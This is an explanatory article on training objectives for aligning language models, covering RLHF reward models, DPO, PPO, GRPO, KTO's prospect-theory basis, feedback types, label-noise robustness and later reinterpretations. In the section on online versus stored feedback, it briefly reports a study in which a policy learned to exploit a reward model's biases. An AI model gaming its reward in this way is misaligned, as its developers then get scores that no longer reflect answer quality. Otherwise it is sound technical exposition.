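# Human-aware alignment objectives built from personalised and fine-grained feedback

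## How models are trained on feedback

An alignment objective is the formula that developers train a model to optimise so that its behaviour suits people. For large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, the formula usually uses human judgements of which of two answers is better or whether a single answer is good. A human-aware objective also includes an assumption about how people judge outcomes, for instance that losses matter more to them than gains of the same size. Personalisation makes the model's behaviour depend on who is using it. Fine-grained feedback identifies which part or quality of an answer was good or bad.

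Suppose two people ask an assistant how to treat a sprained ankle, and both get the same three-line answer. One wanted a short answer and taps thumbs up, while the other wanted a full explanation and taps thumbs down. The company's log now holds two opposite labels for the same question and answer. If the log does not record who tapped, nothing in it distinguishes two people with firm and opposite tastes from two people who hardly care and tapped almost at random. Aiyer and Shao (2026) describe nearly this situation in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* and point out that the formula used in the usual fitting procedure treats the difference as noise around a ranking on which everybody agrees.

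### From demonstrations to a reward model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and write it as $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, produces output $y$ given input $x$. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models, set the pattern for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in chat assistants. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. It then trained GPT-3 to reproduce these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model became the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and later training measures how far the policy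 has moved from it. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields between six and 36 preference pairs, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

To get from pairs to scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two scores:

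$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With equal scores the chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, a lead of two points 88%. The reward model is a network $r_\phi$ that developers fit to the pairs by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

which is small when the network gives preferred answers clearly higher scores than rejected ones.

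The formula uses the same $r$ for everybody. If half the labellers prefer a short answer about ankles and half prefer a long one, the best fit gives both answers the same score, as it would if nobody had a preference. Disagreement is not rare, since OpenAI's trained labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement is carelessness and some is taste, but the loss doesn't distinguish between them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that when different qualities decide different comparisons, people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

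Once the reward model exists, developers train the policy to earn high scores from it, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

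The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy makes an answer than the reference model does, averaged over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data, so a policy whose answers are very different can get high scores for bad text. Without a penalty, the policy also tends to produce only a few high-scoring answers.

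### Direct Preference Optimization

Maximising that objective by reinforcement learning requires a separate reward model and constant sampling from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the objective has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each answer keeps its reference probability times a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation also runs backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt,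 and so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred answer $y_w$ is under the policy than under the reference model. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives that answer's implied reward. The second logarithm does the same for the rejected answer $y_l$. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two rewards into the probability, according to the policy's implied rewards, that a person would choose $y_w$. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the policy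 comes to make the preferred answer twice as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the probability rises only to 53% and the loss falls to 0.63, so training still pushes strongly to widen the gap. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, giving most weight to pairs that the implied rewards rank in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

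In their tests on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. However, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that lowering the DPO loss is not guaranteed to raise the expected reward.

Suppose DPO is trained on preference pairs from the ankle example, where users disagree about whether the short or the long answer is better. If a share $p$ of the labels favours the short answer, the loss reaches its minimum when the policy's odds of short against long equal the reference model's odds times $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. With $p = 0.5$, the factor is 1 and training leaves the odds unchanged. With $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model was neutral between the two answers, the trained model picks the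 short one about 98% of the time, so the 40% of users who prefer the long answer rarely get it.

### PPO and GRPO

The reinforcement-learning methods learn from fresh samples. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced, the policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the update raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than expected. PPO clips the ratio of new to old token probability to a narrow band, so an update gets no extra benefit from moving the ratio beyond it. An additional network, typically about as large as the policy, estimates the expected result. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that network. It samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in that paper, and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Developers now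 often use several of these methods on one model. *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark for detecting training data, describes the typical recipe as combining supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

### Four distinctions between kinds of feedback

All these methods run on "human feedback", a phrase that covers several independent distinctions.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines feedback as explicit when a person gives it on purpose, as with a thumbs up or a star rating, and implicit when it is a side effect of something else the person was doing. The survey classes natural language as explicit, but *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes it as implicit because a model must interpret the words before they can serve as a reward. A follow-up message asking for a shorter answer can therefore count as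 either, so the meaning of a claim about "implicit feedback" depends on which definition it uses. Explicit feedback is easy to interpret but scarce. Only 1–3% of users give a thumbs up or down, according to *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026). Implicit feedback is plentiful but harder to use. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used the content of users' follow-up messages in chat logs and found that it improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

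Whether feedback is paired or unpaired is a separate matter. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is explicit but unpaired, because it rates a single answer. The survey points out that such labels are harder for people to give consistently, since there is no second answer to compare against. DPO cannot use unpaired labels, so Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss that can, called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. They also turned existing pairs into single labels by marking every preferred answer desirable and every rejected one undesirable. They describe this as naive, and it is, because the better of two bad answers gets marked desirable.

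Feedback can be stored, meaning it covers outputs that some model produced before training began, or online, meaning it covers outputs that the current or a very recent version of the policy has just produced. Lanchantin and colleagues tested degrees in between by varying how many training updates passed before they synced the copy of the model that writes answers with the copy being trained. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on prompts from real chats. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers, the model's win rate was 27.3% before training. DPO raised it to 53.2% with stored answers, 81.6% with syncing every ten updates, and 83.1% with syncing at every update. GRPO reached 75.2%. On mathematics problems, DPO on stored answers also trailed, while the versions that used fresher answers, including GRPO, all scored about the same.

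"Online" here refers only to how fresh the answers were. A reward model, not a person, scored every one. *CroCo* (2026), which studies preference tuning across languages, reports the opposite result. DPO on stored answers improved early and then held its level, while online DPO hovered around its starting point. *CroCo* attributes this to the policy learning to exploit the reward model's biases, which each round of fresh answers amplified. Using an outside reward model cannot be the whole cause, since Lanchantin and colleagues used one too. The result more likely depends on how reliable the reward model is for the answers the policy produces as training proceeds.

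The ankle case depends on the last distinction, between pooled and per-user feedback. Per-user feedback keeps a record of who gave it, whereas pooled feedback is combined without one. OpenAI's pipeline used pooled feedback, and the labellers were not the users who had written the prompts. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats annotators and end users as separate groups. It says that annotators' judgements become the "human preferences" of the training data, while most end users have little influence on the design. According to *PEBS* (2026), a reward model fitted to pooled feedback fits an average rater who corresponds to no individual.

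Pooling feedback also mixes remarks that apply to everyone with remarks that apply to one person. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used one model to extract users' criticisms from real conversations and a second to classify them. The second model classified 47.9% as relevant to anyone asking the same question. A human reviewer accepted 86.1% of a sample of these classifications.

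Collecting more pooled pairs does not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot be used to identify the hidden types of annotator who made them; identifying those types requires rankings of three or more answers. Pooled pairs can also give the wrong result for the average user. Suppose 60 out of 100 users prefer the short answer by 0.4 on a usefulness scale and 40 prefer the long one by 0.9. The long answer is more useful on average, but the short answer wins 53% of the votes if usefulness gaps are multiplied by five in the Bradley-Terry formula. This happens because a vote records only which answer a person chose, and strong preferences affect the vote share barely more than moderate ones.

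Aiyer and Shao prove that repeated comparisons by the same user on the same task solve this problem, and that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of how close the contest is. Existing datasets seldom contain such repeated comparisons. In the January 2024 dataset of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead estimates strength of preference by also using the time each labeller took to choose. Under its assumptions, this method recovers the population's average preference from anonymous votes, but that average is not what either ankle patient asked for.

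### Questions left open in 2024

Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that KTO, DPO and PPO's clipped loss all belong to one family, human-aware losses, which score an output by a value function applied to its gain or loss against a reference point. KTO takes its value function from research on monetary gambles, and they thought it almost certain that people judge text differently. They left these questions to later work:

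- Which value functions and reference points describe how people perceive language, and how do these vary between subjects and between individuals?
- How can developers find the best objective for each person and setting, in place of one default?
- How should an objective use more detailed feedback, such as scores, especially when an answer has to satisfy several aims at once?
- Can such objectives work for images and other media, and for models that do not give an explicit probability for each output?
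- When people's feedback is contradictory, how should an objective settle the conflict under different definitions of fairness?
- What should an objective look like if it is to learn from online data, where the policy's implied reward or some outside source of reward has to indicate whether an output was good or bad?
- Which objectives prove better once people use the resulting models in real settings?

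## What makes a training objective human-aware

Ethayarajh and colleagues coined "human-aware" by analogy with "hardware-aware" methods, which engineers design around the limits of a chip. They added that no simple loss is fully aware of human behaviour. Their account of human judgement comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain why people turn down gambles that would make them richer on average.

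### Prospect theory's value function

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, such as what they already have or expected to get. A value function turns that distance into a felt value. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman offered people gambles for money, asked what sure sum they would accept instead, and proposed a formula for the felt value of a gain or loss $z$ relative to the reference point:

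$$v(z) = z^{\alpha}\ \text{ for gains } (z \ge 0), \qquad v(z) = -\lambda\,|z|^{\alpha}\ \text{ for losses } (z < 0)$$

The exponent $\alpha$ bends the curve, so that an extra dollar counts for less the further it lies from the reference point. The factor $\lambda$ makes losses count for more than gains, which is called loss aversion. The median values were $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$. With these numbers, a gain of $100 has a value of 57.5 and a loss of $100 a value of −129.5. Someone with the median values would need a prize of about $251 to accept a coin toss that might cost them $100.

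The parameters vary between people, and a minority avoid risk with losses as well as gains. The full theory also has a weighting function for probabilities, since people overestimate the chance of rare events. Ethayarajh and colleagues left it out because users never see a model's whole probability distribution.

### The definition

To apply the idea to text, one needs a quantity to put in the place of money. Ethayarajh and colleagues use the implied reward from DPO, with a general scaling factor $l(y)$ in place of $\beta$:

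$$r_\theta(x,y) = l(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The factor must be positive. With $l = 1$ the unit is the nat: an output that the policy makes twice as likely as the reference model does has an implied reward of 0.69 nats, and one that it makes ten times as likely has 2.3. The reference point is the average implied reward of some comparison outputs $Y'$, which come from a distribution $Q(Y'|x)$. A loss $f$ is human-aware if it has the form

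$$f(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[a_{x,y}\,v_{x,y}\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[r_\theta(x,Y')]\big)\Big] + C_{\mathcal{D}}$$

for some non-zero coefficients $a_{x,y}$, some constant $C_{\mathcal{D}}$ and some value functions $v_{x,y}$ that never decrease. Once the feedback data $\mathcal{D}$ are fixed, the scaling factor, coefficients, value functions and constant must not depend on the policy or the reference model. Only $Q$ may. The current version of the paper spells out these conditions and revises the proofs, though the theoretical claims stay the same.

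The conditions give a quick test. If the policy and the reference model are the same model, every implied reward and every gain is zero, so the loss is the same number whichever model is used.

DPO passes because its loss in that case is always $\log 2$. The proof fits DPO to the full definition by treating the prompt and the rejected answer together as the input and the preferred answer as the output. The scaling factor is $\beta$, the value function is $\log\sigma$, and the coefficient is −1. $Q$ puts all its weight on the rejected answer, which makes that answer the reference point.

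The proof for PPO's clipped loss takes a longer construction. PPO gives each token an advantage $A$, the surplus benefit of producing it at that position. The proof covers a single update, treats the advantages as fixed feedback data, and uses the policy from before the update as the reference model. PPO's loss has no reference point, so the proof has to find a $Q$ that makes the reference point exactly zero. The log ratio of new to old probability has an average of zero or more over the new policy's tokens, where the average is a KL divergence, and zero or less over the old policy's tokens. Some mixture of the two policies must therefore give an average of zero, and the proof uses that mixture as $Q$. The coefficient is $-A$. The value function is the probability ratio, $e^z$, with a ceiling of $1+\epsilon$ for tokens with a positive advantage and a floor of $1-\epsilon$ for tokens with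 a negative one.

Conditional supervised fine-tuning fails the test. Developers using this method put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each training output and later supply the "good" marker to get good answers. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the training output. It doesn't involve a reference model, so it still varies when the trained model and the reference model are the same. Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) fails for a similar reason. Its loss combines an ordinary language-modelling term with $\max\big(0,\ \delta - \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)}\big)$, which depends on the ratio of the model's own probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers.

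The definition requires very little psychological realism. A straight line qualifies as a value function because it never decreases, even though it has no loss aversion and does not flatten. DPO's curve has a form of loss aversion, since its slope is 0.88 two units below the reference point and 0.12 two units above it. But unlike Tversky and Kahneman's curve, it does not flatten for large losses. PPO's exponential gets steeper as gains grow, until it reaches the ceiling, whereas Tversky and Kahneman found the reverse. The mixture that serves as PPO's $Q$ is there to make the algebra work, and Ethayarajh and colleagues do not propose it as what readers have in mind when they judge an answer. They defend the loose requirement on shape by arguing that the implied reward is already a logarithm and that some people's curves are concave throughout.

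### Deriving KTO

KTO uses the same template with choices closer to Kahneman and Tversky's. Its implied reward is the plain log ratio, with $l = 1$.

The exponent in the power curve makes training numerically unstable, because for any exponent below one the slope is infinite at the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore replaced the curve with the logistic function $\sigma$, which also flattens in both directions, and used $\beta$ to control how quickly it flattens. A larger $\beta$ corresponds to a person who is more cautious about gains and more willing to gamble over losses.

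KTO replaces prospect theory's single factor $\lambda$ with two weights, $\lambda_D$ for outputs labelled desirable and $\lambda_U$ for outputs labelled undesirable. These correspond only loosely to $\lambda$, which applies to any outcome below the reference point. KTO assigns weights by label, so a desirable output gets $\lambda_D$ even if the policy currently places it below the reference point. The two schemes agree only when training has put every desirable output above the reference point and every undesirable one below it.

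With binary feedback there is no rejected answer to compare against. KTO assumes that people judge an output against everything the model might have written, so $Q$ is the policy and the reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence from the reference model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

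where $z_0 = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and $\lambda_y$ is whichever weight applies, which only keeps the loss from going negative.

Computing $z_0$ exactly would require constant sampling from the policy. KTO estimates it from the training batch by moving every output along one place, so that each prompt sits next to an output written for another prompt:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+1}|x_i)}\right), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1$$

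The question about the ankle might be paired with a pasta recipe. Matched outputs would be a worse sample, since many are in the data because they are clearly good or bad, and their implied rewards are extreme. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased, but argue that people's reference points are biased too, because people give too much weight to outputs they have recently rated. But a training batch usually mixes ratings from many people, so its outputs are not the ones that any single person has recently seen.

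In an example batch of three, with $\beta = 0.1$ and both weights at 1, the mismatched log ratios are 2.5, −0.5 and 1.0, so the reference point $\hat z_0$ is 1. The policy makes a desirable output 20 times as likely as the reference model does, which gives an implied reward of 3.0. This is 2.0 above the reference point, so the output's value is $\sigma(0.2) = 0.55$ and its loss is 0.45. The policy makes an undesirable output half as likely as the reference model does, which gives an implied reward of −0.69. This is 1.69 below the reference point, so the output's value is $\sigma(0.169) = 0.54$ and its loss is 0.46. At the reference point, either kind of output would have a loss of 0.5.

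The two outputs then change the model's parameters according to the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x), \qquad z = r_\theta(x,y) - z_0,$$

with a minus sign for desirable outputs, whose probability the update raises, and a plus sign for undesirable ones, whose probability it lowers. Training treats $z_0$ as a constant here. Even so, $z_0$ affects what the model can gain. If the policy raises the probability of a good answer crudely, by making all sorts of answers of that kind likelier, the KL divergence rises as well and the gain does not grow.

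How strongly an example affects the training update depends on $\sigma(\beta z)(1-\sigma(\beta z))$. The table below compares this factor for a desirable output with the one from DPO's curve, $\log\sigma$.

| Scaled gain $\beta z$ | Push with KTO's curve | Push with DPO's curve |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

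With $\beta = 0.1$, a scaled gain of 5 means 50 nats. A 500-token answer reaches that if each token becomes about 10% likelier on average. Both objectives have almost no gradient on good answers that the policy has already learned. They differ on outputs that were labelled desirable but that the policy has made very unlikely, where DPO's gradient is almost at full strength and KTO's is close to zero. Ignoring such an output is right if the label was a mistake, but if the example was correct and merely hard, the model fails to learn it. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data to reduce that risk.

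### Experiments on models of 2023 and 2024

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared two human-aware losses (DPO and a simplified PPO) with two that are not (conditional fine-tuning and SLiC). They trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion on three public preference datasets. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those that would serve as targets in supervised fine-tuning. The human-aware losses did as well or better at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters upwards. Only the 13B and 30B Llama models trained with human-aware losses won at least half their comparisons, and up to 7B no method improved much on supervised fine-tuning. Because the comparison includes only two losses of each kind, and they differ in many other ways, it cannot isolate the effect of being human-aware.

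More surprisingly, the simplified PPO matched DPO everywhere except on the 30B model. It used no reward model and learned from stored answers, with a reward of +1 for each preferred answer and −1 for each rejected one. This result suggested that binary labels might be enough, and led to KTO.

After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size. Without that step, KTO beat DPO on the three Llama models, significantly at 7B and 30B, and the DPO models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. The best-known figures come from Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7B model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, after one pass through the UltraFeedback dataset. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard consists of difficult reasoning tasks. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning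 Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes ORPO as a method without a reference model that adds a preference term based on odds ratios to the usual language-modelling loss.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |
| ORPO | 36.5 | 47.5 | 5.0 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
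| KTO, one output per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 11.6 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with DPO's curve ($\log\sigma$) | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| KTO, $\lambda_D = 0.5$, $\lambda_U = 1$ | 47.0 | 30.5 | – |
| KTO, $\lambda_D = 2$, $\lambda_U = 1$ | 43.0 | 45.3 | – |

KTO scored lower than DPO on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test (31.2 against 36.5). The GSM8K scores in this set of results are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 problems. If so, gaps of about five points between equally good models would be common. KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K would then probably reflect a real difference, but its four-point drop without the reference point could be due to chance.

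Binary labels that come from splitting preference pairs might carry hidden information about the pairing. To rule this out, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples for Llama-7B, which left most undesirable examples unpaired, and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate. The KTO model still outperformed the DPO model. On Mistral-7B, keeping only one output per prompt cut the training data by 72%. KTO trained on this smaller set won 63.1% of its comparisons, while DPO trained on all the data won 60.0%.

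### Does the psychology explain the gains?

If KTO worked because it resembles human judgement, making it resemble that judgement more closely should help. The results in the table are a partial test of this.

Loss aversion is the best-known part of prospect theory, but KTO's main experiments leave it out. They set the weights on desirable and undesirable outputs both to 1, as *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also notes. Setting $\lambda_D = 0.5$ doubles the relative weight of undesirable outputs, which is close to the median person's loss aversion of 2.25, but it lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard from 52.6 to 30.5. For data with unequal numbers of good and bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend mild gain-seeking, with weights that give the desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total influence of the undesirable ones. They suspect that most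 benchmarks reward good outputs more than they punish bad ones, and that the opposite setting might suit a task such as preventing toxic text. If so, the choice of weights depends on the task and is little evidence of how people feel.

The reference point contributes less than the theory suggests. Without it, KTO still beat DPO by 9.5 points on GSM8K. The shape of the value function matters far more, since most of the gain disappears when it is replaced with DPO's $\log\sigma$. Meeting the formal definition of human-aware doesn't explain much of the performance either. KTO with a linear value function meets the definition but collapsed on BIG-Bench Hard, and ORPO, which doesn't meet it because it has no reference model, scored about the same on average as DPO.

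Another problem is that the curve is applied to the implied reward, which is computed from the ratio of two probabilities, while a user who reads advice about an ankle experiences only the text. The same answer read by the same person has an implied reward of zero at the start of training and perhaps 3 nats a day later. Ethayarajh and colleagues answer that when the policy reaches the optimum of the RLHF objective, the implied reward equals the true reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. During training, however, it measures how far the model has moved. They also drop probability weighting because people can't see the model's distribution. That reason is hard to square with their choice of reference point, because people who can't see the distribution can't compare an answer with its average either.

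The experiment with human judges offers better support. Paid annotators compared answers from KTO and DPO versions of Mistral-7B with answers from the dataset, making 214 comparisons for each version. KTO won 72.9% and DPO 62.1%, a gap of about 11 points, compared with about 5 when GPT-4 was the judge. To explain why people might favour KTO more strongly, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that preferences do not determine values. For example, if one pair of answers has rewards of 0 and 1 and another has rewards of 5 and 6, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the same 73% preference for the higher-reward answer in each pair. But if the reference point is 3, both answers in the first pair are disappointing and both in the second are welcome, a difference that a method fitted only to preferences cannot capture.

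The proof assumes that the reference point stays fixed when all the rewards for a prompt rise together. If the reference point were the average of those rewards, it would rise with them and the values would not change. The margins of error on the four win rates are between 3.6 and 5.7 points, so the wider gap among human judges could easily be due to chance.

### Robustness to wrong labels

KTO's curve has a statistical property that needs no psychology. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study losses for which $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ always equals some constant $K$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped at random, the expected loss becomes

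$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K,$$

which is the original loss, shrunk and shifted. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, its minimum is in the same place. With equal weights, KTO's loss is $1-\sigma(u)$ for a desirable output and $\sigma(u)$ for an undesirable one, where $u$ is the scaled gain, and these always sum to 1. For DPO's logistic loss the sum is 1.4 at $z = 0$ and 5.0 at $z = 5$, so wrong labels pull the fit away from confident answers.

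Nishimori and colleagues tested the sigmoid curve in otherwise ordinary DPO, with preference pairs and no prospect theory. They trained Llama-3.2 3B on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. When they flipped 40% of the labels, DPO's win rate fell from 60.3% to 55.5%, while the sigmoid version's fell from 63.3% to 60.7%. The sigmoid version was three points ahead before they flipped any labels, as one would expect if the original labels already contain errors. UltraFeedback is also the dataset on which KTO made its big gains. In a simpler test, a network learned to pick the larger of two handwritten digits with 20% of labels flipped. Its accuracy was 85.6% with the sigmoid loss and 73.9% with the logistic loss.

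This account explains why flattening helps. It also fits the damage done by unequal weights, since the two losses no longer add up to a constant when $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ differ. *FocalPO* (2025) started from computer vision and reached a similar remedy, reducing the influence of pairs that the model struggles to rank. The theory does not cover KTO completely. Nishimori and colleagues allow errors to be more common in one direction than the other, but their argument requires swapping the two answers in a pair, which is impossible with single thumbs-up labels. They also assume that errors are equally likely on every example, although people make more mistakes when answers are close. Symmetric losses also recover only which output is better, not by how much.

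### KTO as a classifier

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, explain learning from thumbs up and down without human values of any kind. They train the model as a classifier that predicts the label, using the implied reward as its score, now with DPO's factor $\beta$ included. The usual loss for such a classifier is binary cross-entropy, and it is always larger than the DPO loss on the same outputs:

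$$-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) \;<\; -\log\sigma(r_w - \delta) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(-(r_l - \delta)\big)$$

for any constant $\delta$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the good and the bad output. The inequality holds because multiplying out $(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})$ gives $1+e^{-(a+b)}$ plus two positive terms. Pushing the right-hand side down therefore puts a falling ceiling on the DPO loss, even though the classifier never sees a pair.

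The classifier loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, and $\delta$ determines how tight the bound is. With rewards of 3 and 1, the DPO loss is 0.13. The classifier loss is 1.36 with $\delta = 0$ and reaches its minimum of 0.63 with $\delta = 2$, halfway between the two rewards. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) therefore sets $\delta$ midway between the average reward of good outputs and that of bad ones. $\delta$ has the same role as KTO's reference point, but BCO uses it to tighten the bound.

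Jung and colleagues also recorded KTO's reference point while training an 8B Llama model on the Capybara dataset. It dropped to zero early and stayed there. Ethayarajh and colleagues had predicted this for models that first go through supervised fine-tuning on the same good answers, and they suggest setting the reference point to zero in that case to save computation. In this common set-up, KTO therefore runs without a working reference point. Jung and colleagues argue that the floor at zero also does harm, because the average reward of the stored outputs must fall below zero for the policy to move away from the reference model, and KTO keeps pulling it back. Consistent with this, their KTO models stayed closer to the reference model than DPO and BCO models did, and behaved much like a plain classifier with $\delta = 0$, including in the length of their answers.

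### Alignment as divergence estimation

A third explanation starts from two collections of outputs, good ones with distribution $\mathcal{D}^+$ and bad ones with distribution $\mathcal{D}^-$. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, show that common alignment losses estimate how far apart the two distributions are. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) gives the general form:

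$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[g(r_\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}\big[f^*(g(r_\theta))\big], \qquad \inf_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,D_f(\mathcal{D}^+\,\|\,\mathcal{D}^-)$$

The convex function $f$ determines the distance measure $D_f$, and $f^*$ is its convex conjugate. The function $g$ increases with the implied reward. Haldar and colleagues match KTO with total variation distance, BCO with Jensen-Shannon divergence, and DPO with its own divergence.

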